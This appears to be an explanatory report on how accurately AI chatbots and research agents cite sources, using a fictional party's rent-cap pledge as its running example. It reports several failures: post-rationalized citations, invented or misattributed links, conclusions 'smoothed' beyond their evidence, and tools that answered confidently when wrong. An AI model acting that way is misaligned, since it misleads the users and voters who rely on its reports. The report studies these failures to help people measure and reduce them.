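A marker that the model writes can in principle carry information that matching passages to the text afterward can't. The model chooses "[2]" while the passages are in its input, and the processing that led it to write "3%" can also influence which passage it cites. But next-token prediction doesn't require that influence. The marker normally comes after the sentence (OpenAI's sample prompts ask for it after the punctuation), so the model has already written the claim when it chooses a source. The model can therefore cite passage 2 for a figure it remembered, which is called post-rationalization. Estimating how often this happens takes experiments that change or remove the passages, because the marker doesn't show where the figure came from.

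### Selecting quotations before writing

In another design, the model first copies the relevant sentences from the retrieved passages. Software can then search the original documents for each quotation and discard any that doesn't appear word for word. The model writes its answer using only the remaining quotations, and each citation points to one of them.

The reader gets an exact sentence to look for, and the answer can't draw on a retrieved passage that the model didn't quote. However, the model may still add something from memory that no quotation contains.

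An exact quotation can also mislead. Suppose the heading on page 41 was "Social housing" and the sentence below it was "We will cap rent increases at 3% a year." If the model copied the sentence without the heading, the quotation would pass the software's test, but private tenants reading the answer could think the cap applied to them.

The available evidence isn't encouraging, but it comes from a looser version of the design. Qian and colleagues tested Snippet, a method that gives the model extracts instead of full passages. All five of their models answered less accurately with extracts, and their citation scores fell by 3 to 9 points out of 100. For three of the models, citation quality fell most on questions that need facts from several passages, perhaps because the extracts left out the details that connected them. These were small models, and verified quotations might work better.

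### Drafting, checking and revising

VeriCite, the system that Qian and colleagues built, adds checks before the reader sees anything. It works in three stages:

1. The model receives the question and the five best passages and writes a draft with numbered citations. Software splits the draft into statements, and an entailment model checks whether the cited passages, taken together, imply each one. The system discards those that fail.
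2. The model looks at each passage separately and decides whether it helps to answer the question. If so, it answers from that passage alone. The entailment model checks the resulting statements against the passage, and software labels the survivors with the passage's number.
3. The model receives all the surviving statements, along with the original passages, and combines them into a readable answer, removing repetition and merging citations.

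If the draft claimed that the Harbour Party would cap all rent increases at 3%, the first check should discard the sentence, because the pledge on page 41 covers only social housing. The second stage might then recover the pledge with the limit to social housing included.

In the second stage, the model had only one passage in its input, so a tracer can also rule out any influence from other retrieved documents, which ordinary markers don't allow. The model's memory may still have shaped the statement.

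#### The gains

The team tested VeriCite with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 2,948 questions. These included 948 ambiguous factual questions (the ASQA set), 1,000 requests for explanations from a Reddit forum (ELI5), and 1,000 questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA and MuSiQue). The main measure of citation quality was F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

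Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support.

Compared with a single prompt containing numbered passages, VeriCite raised every model's overall citation F1 by 6 to 12 points, to between 50 and 59 out of 100. The accuracy of the answers changed by less than one point.

Most of the improvement in citations comes from the entailment check. With Llama 3 on the ASQA questions, the full system scored 77.7. Without the check it scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.5 the same model scored with a single prompt. Redrafting alone did not improve the citations, although it did make the answers more accurate.

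The gain may be overstated, because the scoring method also relies on an entailment model, which favors a system that filters its sentences with one. But the team also tried DeepSeek-R1, a large general-purpose model, as the checker on 200 questions. The system scored 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1 and 80.1 with the entailment model, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from filtering and grading with the same kind of model.

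#### Losses and costs

On the Reddit questions, all five models were one to two points less accurate than with the single prompt. These "how" and "why" questions are the closest in the test to "Why does the Harbour Party want a rent cap?" A filter that removes unsupported statements will also remove some true ones, and in a political answer, one of those could be the sentence that qualifies the rest.

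The last stage receives only statements that have passed a check, but nothing checks the text it produces. Llama 3's citation recall on ASQA was 81%, so almost a fifth of the statements in the final answers still lacked full support. An operator who adopts this design should run the check again on the finished answer.

Qian and colleagues don't report how much computation VeriCite uses overall. As a rough guide, with five passages it can call the language model up to 12 times for one question (one draft, five judgements of usefulness, five single-passage answers and one revision), while a plain RAG system calls it once. VeriCite also runs entailment checks. This may be practical for a manifesto chatbot that can store its answers to common questions, but less so for a general chatbot that answers live.

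### Citing during or after writing

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared systems that cite while writing with systems that add or verify citations afterwards. Nearly all their tests used the same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions and claims. For each set, they knew which sources a good answer should cite. "Correctness" combines precision and recall against that list in the same way as F1, and "coverage" is meant to show how much of the list appears in the answer. The closest like-for-like comparison is between the two basic versions with retrieval:

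| Test set | Correctness, citing during | Correctness, citing after | Coverage, citing during | Coverage, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FEVER (checking single claims) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage on every dataset, and citing during writing gave higher correctness on three of the four, though the two were nearly equal on REASONS. More elaborate methods widened the gap on FEVER. A method that reasons step by step while citing scored 0.94 for correctness but only 0.27 for coverage, while a method that searches and verifies after drafting scored 0.77 and 0.74. The step-by-step method also took longer on ALCE, about 17 seconds per question compared with 6.

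Two people experienced in checking AI citations then read samples from every method. On average, they judged that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of answers when citations were added afterwards and 69% when they were added during writing. They found a source that was invented or outside the collection in 37% and 41% of answers, respectively. These averages include versions without retrieval, so they overstate the problem for a typical RAG service.

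The study supports a trade-off, but some of its numbers are hard to interpret. Its definitions of coverage and recall are almost identical, yet in one test on scientific papers coverage was 0.95 and recall 0.02. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored 0.88 for correctness without retrieval and 0.34 with it. Saxena and colleagues don't explain this exception to their conclusion that retrieval is the main driver of citation quality. The more elaborate methods also differ in more than timing, since the late one includes a verification step.

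Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written for high-stakes uses, and citing during writing where precision matters most. This advice needs qualifying for tracing political answers, because their measures compare citations with a list of suitable sources and don't test whether the model used them. Citations added afterwards may give a voter more pages to check, but they can't show where a claim came from. An operator could combine the two methods by having the model cite as it writes, checking those citations, and then searching for sources that support the uncited sentences. The interface should label the later citations as supporting material so that readers don't mistake them for the sources of the answer.

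### What commercial interfaces return

Companies that build on commercial models use an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The API's response contains more detail about citations than most readers see, and the details differ between companies.

#### Anthropic

With Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer supplies the documents. Software splits PDFs and plain text into sentences, and Claude returns its answer in blocks of text, each of which can have a list of citations. Each citation includes the wording of the cited passage and its location, given as start and end character positions for plain text or a page range for PDFs. The end of a range is excluded, so a citation of page 41 starts at 41 and ends at 42, and a developer who overlooks this would send readers to an extra page.

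Claude writes each citation in a standard format, and software then works out the location and copies the wording from the document. The quotation is genuine even if the model would have misremembered it. In May 2026, Anthropic still told developers that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", but by November it had dropped that sentence from the documentation. Anthropic makes a similar promise in a code guide, which states that the feature won't return citations to documents or locations the developer didn't provide.

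The model still chooses which passage to cite and how to word the claim, and it may cite nothing. When developers use the feature to extract facts from a document, Anthropic advises them to check that each fact has a citation, because the API doesn't guarantee one. The feature also can't cite a scanned PDF without readable text, which could rule out older manifestos and campaign leaflets.

#### OpenAI

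For each page it cites, OpenAI's web search returns the URL, the title and two character positions that mark which part of the answer the citation covers. It does not mark the relevant sentence on the page, so readers have to find it.

Developers can also request a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. The response also records the model's actions, which can include searching, opening a page and looking for text within it. These records are valuable to a tracer because software logs them as the search runs. If the landlords' association's guide is on the list but not among the citations, it may have shaped the answer, but the list can't show that it did.

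#### Google

Google's *GroundingMetadata* describes a response with two lists. One gives the address, title and domain of each retrieved web page. The other contains segments of the answer, each with the numbers of the pages that are supposed to support it. If a segment about a rent cap has the numbers 1 and 3, the developer looks up those entries in the first list and links to the pages. A newer Google interface attaches the address directly to a segment of the answer, much as OpenAI's does. In both formats, web citations identify the page but not the sentence on it.

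Google used to add a score from 0 to 1 for its confidence that a page supported the segment. From Gemini 2.5 onwards the list of scores is empty, so developers can no longer use it to hide weak citations. The older format also measures positions in bytes. A letter such as "ü" usually takes two bytes, so software that counts characters instead will put citations slightly out of place in German or Icelandic answers.

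Google's reference doesn't explain how the system connects segments to pages, so an outsider can't tell whether Gemini selected the source while generating the text or a later step matched it to the finished text. Someone auditing a political chatbot built on any of these services should ask its operator to keep the full API responses and the passages the model received. The displayed link alone doesn't preserve the search queries, the uncited pages or the exact text each citation covered.

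## Checking that the link leads to the original page

An operator can consult the full API response, but most people who want to trace an answer have only the displayed link. Suppose the chatbot's sentence about the Harbour Party's 3% rent cap links to a page on the party's website. Checking the link takes five steps:

1. Open the address exactly as the answer gives it, in an ordinary browser, and note the address where the browser ends up.
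2. Confirm that this is the cited page and not an error message, a login screen or the site's front page.
3. Confirm that it is the original. Search for a distinctive sentence in quotation marks, and look for a line crediting another outlet.
4. Record the publisher, the author, the date of publication and the date of any update. For a manifesto, record which election it was written for.
5. Save a dated copy of the page along with the answer.

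### Why a link may not open

A model that writes out full addresses rather than only passage numbers may write an address from memory. Web addresses follow patterns, so a model that has seen thousands of them can easily produce a plausible one for a page that never existed.

A link can also fail while the page is still online. Some services send clicks through their own address, which forwards the browser to the page. If the service stops forwarding, the link stops working. After a party redesigns its website, the old manifesto's address may forward to the front page. The link then appears to work, which is why the first step includes noting the final address.

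Software can test many links at once by requesting each page and reading the status code that the server returns. Code 200 means that the server delivered a page, 404 that it found none, and 403 that it refused the request. Many sites block automated requests but open normally for people. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used a real browser to open 600 links whose test results were unclear. They found that 89% led to working sites, including 99.7% of the 383 that had returned a 403. A person should therefore open links that return a 403 before anyone reports them as broken. Code 200 is weak evidence that a link works, because a site may return it along with a page that reads "not found".

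If the page really is gone, the next place to look is the Wayback Machine, the nonprofit Internet Archive's public collection of dated copies of web pages. A copy proves that the page existed and may show what it contained when the chatbot answered.

### Copies in place of originals

A working link may lead to someone else's copy of an article. Some copies are syndicated, or republished with permission, and others are stolen. *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), a study from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes one of each. When researchers gave ChatGPT a quotation from a New York Times piece about an endangered whale species, it cited DMS Retail, a site that had copied the whole article without credit. For a quotation from MIT Tech Review, it cited Government Technology, which had syndicated the piece.

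Publishers that block AI companies can unintentionally cause a link to lead to a copy instead of the original page. A site's robots.txt file lists which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may read the site. The Times had blocked all of OpenAI's crawlers, but they could still read the copy. MIT Tech Review allowed the search crawler and still lost the citation, so allowing a crawler doesn't guarantee a link to the original.

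Paywalls can also keep a reader from reaching the original page. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four models with web search about 140 recent Canadian news articles. The answers covered the distinctive reporting of paywalled articles (64%) about as often as that of free ones (70%). The models could usually find the story elsewhere, through wire services, aggregators or competing outlets. Sometimes they cited the paywalled page, which a reader without a subscription can't check.

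The answer's text rarely names the publisher. When Bridgman and Owen asked general questions about the news, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but the share that named the original outlet in the text ranged from 1% to 16%, depending on the model.

### The Tow Center's test of eight search tools

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, is the best-known test of whether chatbots find the original page. It covered ChatGPT, Perplexity, the paid Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Grok 2 and Grok 3.

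The researchers chose 20 news publishers, including some that blocked AI crawlers and some that had contracts with AI companies. They picked ten articles at random from each publisher and selected an excerpt from each article by hand. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. They then asked each tool to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total.

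The researchers checked by hand whether each answer gave the right article, publisher and URL. They graded an answer as correct if all three were right, correct but incomplete if some were right and the rest missing, partially incorrect if some were right and others wrong, and completely incorrect if all three were wrong or missing. They used separate labels for answers that gave no information and for cases where the publisher had blocked the tool's crawler.

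Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid tools got more answers right than their free versions but also more wrong, mainly because they declined less often.

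Grok 3 cited links that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers, sometimes after naming the right article. More than half of Gemini's answers had invented or broken links. Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's home page instead of the article, an error that simply testing whether the link works would miss.

Licensing deals, which often give an AI company direct access to a publisher's articles, did not guarantee accurate citations. Time had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately, though not every time. A deal with OpenAI also covered the San Francisco Chronicle, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no web address for that article. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the ten articles from the Texas Tribune, a Perplexity partner.

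#### What the task leaves out

In the test, the tool had to use an excerpt to find the one article it came from. But if a voter asks what the Harbour Party would do about rents, several pages may contain the answer, and the chatbot can cite whichever one its search finds. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of how many citations in ordinary political answers are wrong. The test also doesn't cover whether a cited page supports what the chatbot writes.

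It also can't show how much better Google is, because the researchers left out any excerpt that Google failed to find. They also ran each query only once, and answers can vary. In the centre's 2024 test, ChatGPT credited a Washington Post article to the New York Times on one attempt and identified it correctly, with a working link, on another.

The test resembles the third step of the procedure, which is finding the original source of a sentence. The test's results are a good reason to use an ordinary search engine for that step.

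### Invented links in research reports

Rao and colleagues studied the links that AI systems produce when they answer research questions. Their main comparison covers about 23,000 links that ten systems gave in answers to questions on finance, science and technology. Eight of the systems were models with web search, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

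One study tested whether each link opened. It set aside links that returned a 403 error and looked up the remaining failures in the Wayback Machine. A dead link with an archived copy counted as stale, and one without a copy counted as invented.

| System | Links | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
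| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

These rates are far below Grok 3's in the Tow Center test, but a long report can still contain many bad links. Gemini's agent averaged 113 links per question, so about 15 of them would be invented. Rao and colleagues report that the deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the models with ordinary search. The agents' higher rate comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than most of the models with ordinary search.

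The two kinds of failure have different causes. A stale link suggests that the system found a real page that has since gone offline. The link may have worked at first, because Rao and colleagues tested answers that another team had collected earlier. In the four smaller sets of OpenAI links, the archive had no copy of any page whose link failed, which is consistent with the system writing those addresses without a search result.

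However, the archive is incomplete. If a local branch of the Harbour Party posts a leaflet and deletes it before anyone archives it, this method will count a link to the leaflet as invented. When the archive has no copy of a page, someone tracing a political answer should therefore look further before accusing the chatbot of fabrication.

#### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also built a program, urlhealth, that runs the same kind of test while a model is working. The model drafts an answer, sends its links to the program, and replaces or removes those that fail, over several rounds if necessary. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

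The real improvement may be smaller because the earlier links seem to come from the search tools' records of the pages they returned. For GPT-5.1, there were about 46 of these links per question, compared with 11 once it used the program. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the final links. The method needs a capable model. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

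When a model finds a page to replace a dead link, it adds that citation after the sentence was written, so the page can't be where the sentence came from. Operators who let a model replace links should keep a record of the replacements.

### What has improved since 2025

Links in ordinary chats now rarely fail. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and classified links much as Rao and colleagues did. They counted 2.0% of the search results cited by ChatGPT as invented, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek, 1.1% for Claude and 0.3% for Grok. Another 0.3% to 1.6% were stale, and the researchers couldn't verify about 8% to 10%.

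Even these low figures probably overstate how often the model invented links. The links had appeared in the search results, so the model can't have made them up unless the search tool returned a false address. Many were probably real pages that disappeared before the archive copied them.

Amani and colleagues also sent 1,000 prompts to newer models through their APIs. Of the search results the models cited, 1 of 526 counted as invented for GPT-5.3, 5 of 4,364 for Grok 4.3, and 121 of 6,790 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate benchmark in which more than 94% of links worked for 12 of 14 models.

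The studies use different questions, so the drop from Grok 3's 154 error pages doesn't measure progress precisely. Some of the donated Grok chats also used Grok 3, which suggests that the Tow Center's unusual task accounts for part of the difference. None of the newer studies repeats that task, and the Canadian audit found models still relying on free versions of paywalled stories in 2026. There is therefore strong evidence that more links now open, but only weak evidence that more of them lead to the original page.

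Some strong recent models still write web addresses from memory while they research. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, found that 26.7% of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to read were on sites that hadn't appeared in its earlier searches, compared with less than 5% for most other systems. These attempts failed significantly more often than attempts to open pages found by search, either because the address was invented or because the site blocked the agent. A failed attempt does not necessarily end up as a citation.

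### Saving the page before it changes

A link that passes every check today may no longer lead to the original page next month. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. An edited page is harder to notice than a missing one. If the Harbour Party raises its proposed cap from 3% to 5% on the same page, a reader who follows the link later will think the chatbot got the figure wrong. A dated copy of the page would show that the proposed cap was 3% when the chatbot answered.

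Submitting a page to the Wayback Machine is the easiest way to make a copy that others can check, but more and more news publishers are restricting its access. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that the New York Times, the Guardian and USA Today Co. had already started blocking it because they feared AI companies would use their archived articles as training data. According to heise online's *Fighting AI training*, European media are doing the same. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) also lists Reddit, one of the sites that ChatGPT's search returns most often. As more pages go unarchived, it will become harder to tell whether a missing article was deleted or made up by the AI.

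Anyone checking a political answer should keep their own copy as well, such as a PDF of the full page with its address and when it was saved. A private copy is weaker evidence than a public archive because others have to trust that nobody altered it. The operator of a manifesto chatbot can offer better evidence by publishing the exact edition it loaded and linking each citation to both that file and the party's own page.

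## Checking that the cited page supports the claim

Once the right page is open, the reader has to compare it with the sentence that cites it. This is manageable for one citation, but an operator who wants to know whether a manifesto chatbot is improving has to do it for hundreds or thousands, and needs a rule for turning the comparisons into a score.

### Citation recall and citation precision

The standard rule comes from ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). Software splits each answer into sentences and computes two scores.

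For citation recall, a sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, taken together, fully support it. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's recall is the average over all its sentences.

Citation precision is the average score over all citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence passed the recall test and the citation isn't superfluous. A citation is superfluous if its passage alone doesn't support the sentence but the sentence's other citations together do.

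Suppose the manifesto chatbot gives this answer about the Harbour Party:

> The party would cap rent increases in social housing at 3% a year [1]. A new rent board would hear tenants' complaints [1][2]. The party also promises 12,000 new social homes by 2030 [3]. It argues that rents have risen faster than wages for ten years. The cap would take effect in January.

All three citations lead to the manifesto. Page 41, cited as [1], contains the cap and the rent board. Page 40, cited as [2], contains only the complaint that rents have outpaced wages. Page 44, cited as [3], contains a promise of 8,000 homes.

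| Sentence | Citations | Comparison with the manifesto | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1] | Page 41 states the cap | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | [1][2] | Page 41 states it; page 40 adds nothing | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | [3] | Page 44 gives a different figure | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | none | | 0 | |
| 5 | none | | 0 | |

Recall is 2/5, or 40%, and precision is 2/4, or 50%. Both numbers are necessary because if the chatbot had cited only the first sentence, precision would be 100%, but recall would fall to 20%.

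The fourth and fifth sentences both score zero, although page 40 supports the fourth, which needs only a marker, and nothing supports the fifth. Amani and colleagues found that in real chats, too, a substantial share of claims in chatbots' answers could be traced to pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. A low recall score can therefore mean missing markers, invented claims or both, and an operator has to read the failures to find out which.

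### From the first audit to May 2026

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) was the first audit of this kind. Across 1,450 queries, 34 annotators checked answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat against the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

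The systems did worse than average on the questions most like political ones. On essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, which include politics and current events, recall was 44.3% and precision 67.8%. On debate topics, precision was 70.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that systems write unsupported statements when the search finds no page that answers the question directly.

A well-supported answer can also be useless. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat instead copied accurate sentences about biological evolution. Across the four services, those with more precise citations got lower usefulness ratings, though four are too few to establish a general rule.

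Later models did better, but it is hard to tell by how much. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of the statements GPT-4o wrote with web search were not supported by their sources.

The most detailed recent figures come from Onweller and colleagues, who had 14 models write research reports on 130 general questions. Software paired each sentence with the page it cited. The first of their three tests found that nearly all links worked. For the other two, a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it confirmed the sentence's facts.

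For the 11 commercial models, at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the judge confirmed the facts in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored 48%, below GPT-5.2's 59%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who sees that a cited page is about the right subject therefore still knows little about whether the sentence is accurate.

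The team also limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make before writing. The share of confirmed citations fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The proposed explanation is information overload: a model that has gathered more pages mixes up which fact came from which page.

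### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Several features of the May study could make good citations look bad. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. This doesn't affect the Harbour Party answer, because its uncited sentences come last and the software ignores them. The judge would confirm two of four pairs. But if the sentence about new homes moved to the end, its link to page 44 would also cover the sentences about wages and January. Page 44 supports neither, so the score would drop from 2/4 to 2/6 even though the wording stayed the same.

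The judge also checks one page at a time, so it can't confirm a comparison of two parties that depends on both manifestos. It could reject both citations, although ALCE would accept them.

Cases where the judge is uncertain count as failures. This is fair to a reader, who couldn't confirm the claim either, but an uncertain verdict isn't evidence that the model misreported the page. The judge could also be uncertain because it wasn't given enough of the page. For the relevance test, the team cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly two printed pages. They don't mention doing this for the test of facts, but if they did, a correct citation to page 41 of a manifesto would have failed.

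The published success rates suggest a sample of about 30 queries per model instead of 130. These rates give the share of queries that produced a report with valid citations, and all of them are multiples of one thirtieth (16.7%, 83.3%, 96.7% and so on).

The judge makes mistakes. Two months later, several of the same researchers tested eight judges and reported that they wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of good citations (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*). The test used a single report full of planted errors, so the rates may not apply to ordinary text. If they did, the May figures would be too low.

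The May results themselves limit how large this correction can be. Let *s* be the true share of supported citations, *r* the share of good citations that the judge wrongly rejects, and *a* the share of bad ones that it wrongly accepts. Then

confirmed share = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

The judge confirmed 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations, so even if all of them were good, it wrongly rejected no more than 23% of the good ones. If it was equally strict with GPT-5.4, at most 62% (0.477 / 0.768) of that model's citations were good. The judge's strictness alone therefore can't explain why more than half of GPT-5.4's citations failed. Citation placement could still explain part of the difference between the models, because a model that puts one link at the end of each paragraph would lose more points than one that cites every sentence.

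The fall with deeper search is harder to dismiss, because the scoring stayed the same throughout. But longer searches could produce longer passages between citations, which would lower the score for the reason just given. The fall is uneven, too. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 over the next 90, and 20 at the last step. Some scores in the table may rest on few citations. Claude's published percentages at 50 calls would fit as few as 49 citations. We can safely conclude that more searching didn't make citations more accurate, as Rao and colleagues also found for links, but the size of the decline is much less certain.

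### Newer models and overconfident conclusions

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures "smoothing" in newer models, which occurs when a report's conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence it cites. For example, a report might conclude that rent caps reduce construction and cite five studies, two of which found this only for strict caps. Each citation could pass a support check even though the conclusion is misleading.

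The software extracts a report's main conclusions and has two agents search all the cited documents, one for evidence that supports each conclusion and the other for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means that the report left out something material.

On questions about AI research, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Severe cases, with scores of 4 or 5, were rare except for Gemini, at 35%. The judge may be too strict here too, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more.

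One cause is that the models rarely read the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet of the Harbour Party's manifesto could easily contain "cap rent increases at 3% a year" and end before "in social housing".

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the pages they had cited and told them to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change worked nearly as well alone. The operator of a manifesto chatbot could do the same by sending the model whole sections instead of short passages and telling it to keep every condition.

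These results also cast some doubt on information overload as an explanation. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within any one system, reports with more documents were no worse. The experiment suggests that depth of reading matters more than the number of sources.

Exact figures remain a problem for recent models too. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test in which research agents had to find papers on a heart protein and extract measurements from them. Averaged over seven kinds of data, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 37.1%. The task is much harder than copying a number from a manifesto, and 37% of the real papers the agents cited were behind paywalls or otherwise closed.

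None of these studies repeats the May measurement on newer models, so they don't establish a clear trend from 2023 to late 2026. They do show that a link to a relevant page is still poor evidence that the page supports the text.

### Where a multi-agent system introduces the error

In deep research systems with several agents, searchers collect and shorten web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator combines the notes into the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find the step at which an unsupported sentence goes wrong. They compare each agent's output only with what that agent received, and sort the errors into four types:

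- **Hallucination.** The notes give the cap as 3%, but the report gives it as 5%.
- **Reliance on uncited input.** The report repeats a note that had no citation.
- **Uncited output.** The note had a citation, but the report drops it.
- **Insufficient citations.** The report compares two parties but keeps only one manifesto's citation.

To trace an error, the software starts with the final report and tests the agent that wrote it. If that agent made no mistake, the software moves back to the agent that supplied the text, and continues until it finds an error or reaches the original page.

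The team tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model, 95% of errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it.

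A sentence that lost its citation between the notes and the report may be accurate, but a voter may be unable to trace it. An invented statistic with a link attached is worse, because the link makes it look checked.

The 84.7% probably overstates the orchestrator's role. AI-Q's researcher agent made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled from its notes, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reach the report, but the tracing method also misses some because it works backward from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher drops "in social housing" and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method records only the orchestrator's error. The software's verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

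Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall from about 65% to 70%. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction. The gain in recall is only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty of about four points on each figure. An operator can try both fixes without training a new model.

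### How automatic checks decide, and how they err

Two kinds of software can replace human annotators. One is an entailment model, which VeriCite uses to check its drafts. ALCE uses one with 11 billion parameters that returns only yes or no. Its results matched those of human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements.

The averages were much closer. For one version of ChatGPT, the software measured a recall of 75.3% and the annotators 74.7%, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. An entailment check is therefore better for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for deciding whether a particular sentence about a party is supported.

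The main weakness of checking citations with an entailment model is that a yes-or-no answer can't express partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims, where one passage supports both and another supports only the second. ALCE's rule treats the citation to the second passage as superfluous, although a careful writer might well have included it. Several long passages together can also exceed the model's input limit, so the supporting text gets cut off.

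The other option is to give a general language model written instructions. The prompt contains the claim and the text of the page, and the model returns a verdict with a short explanation. Leung and colleagues score a claim 1 if it is supported and 0 otherwise. *CompareDR* (2026) has separate labels for full support, partial support, contradiction and insufficient material. Its instructions require the model to preserve conditions, dates and qualifications, and not to treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction.

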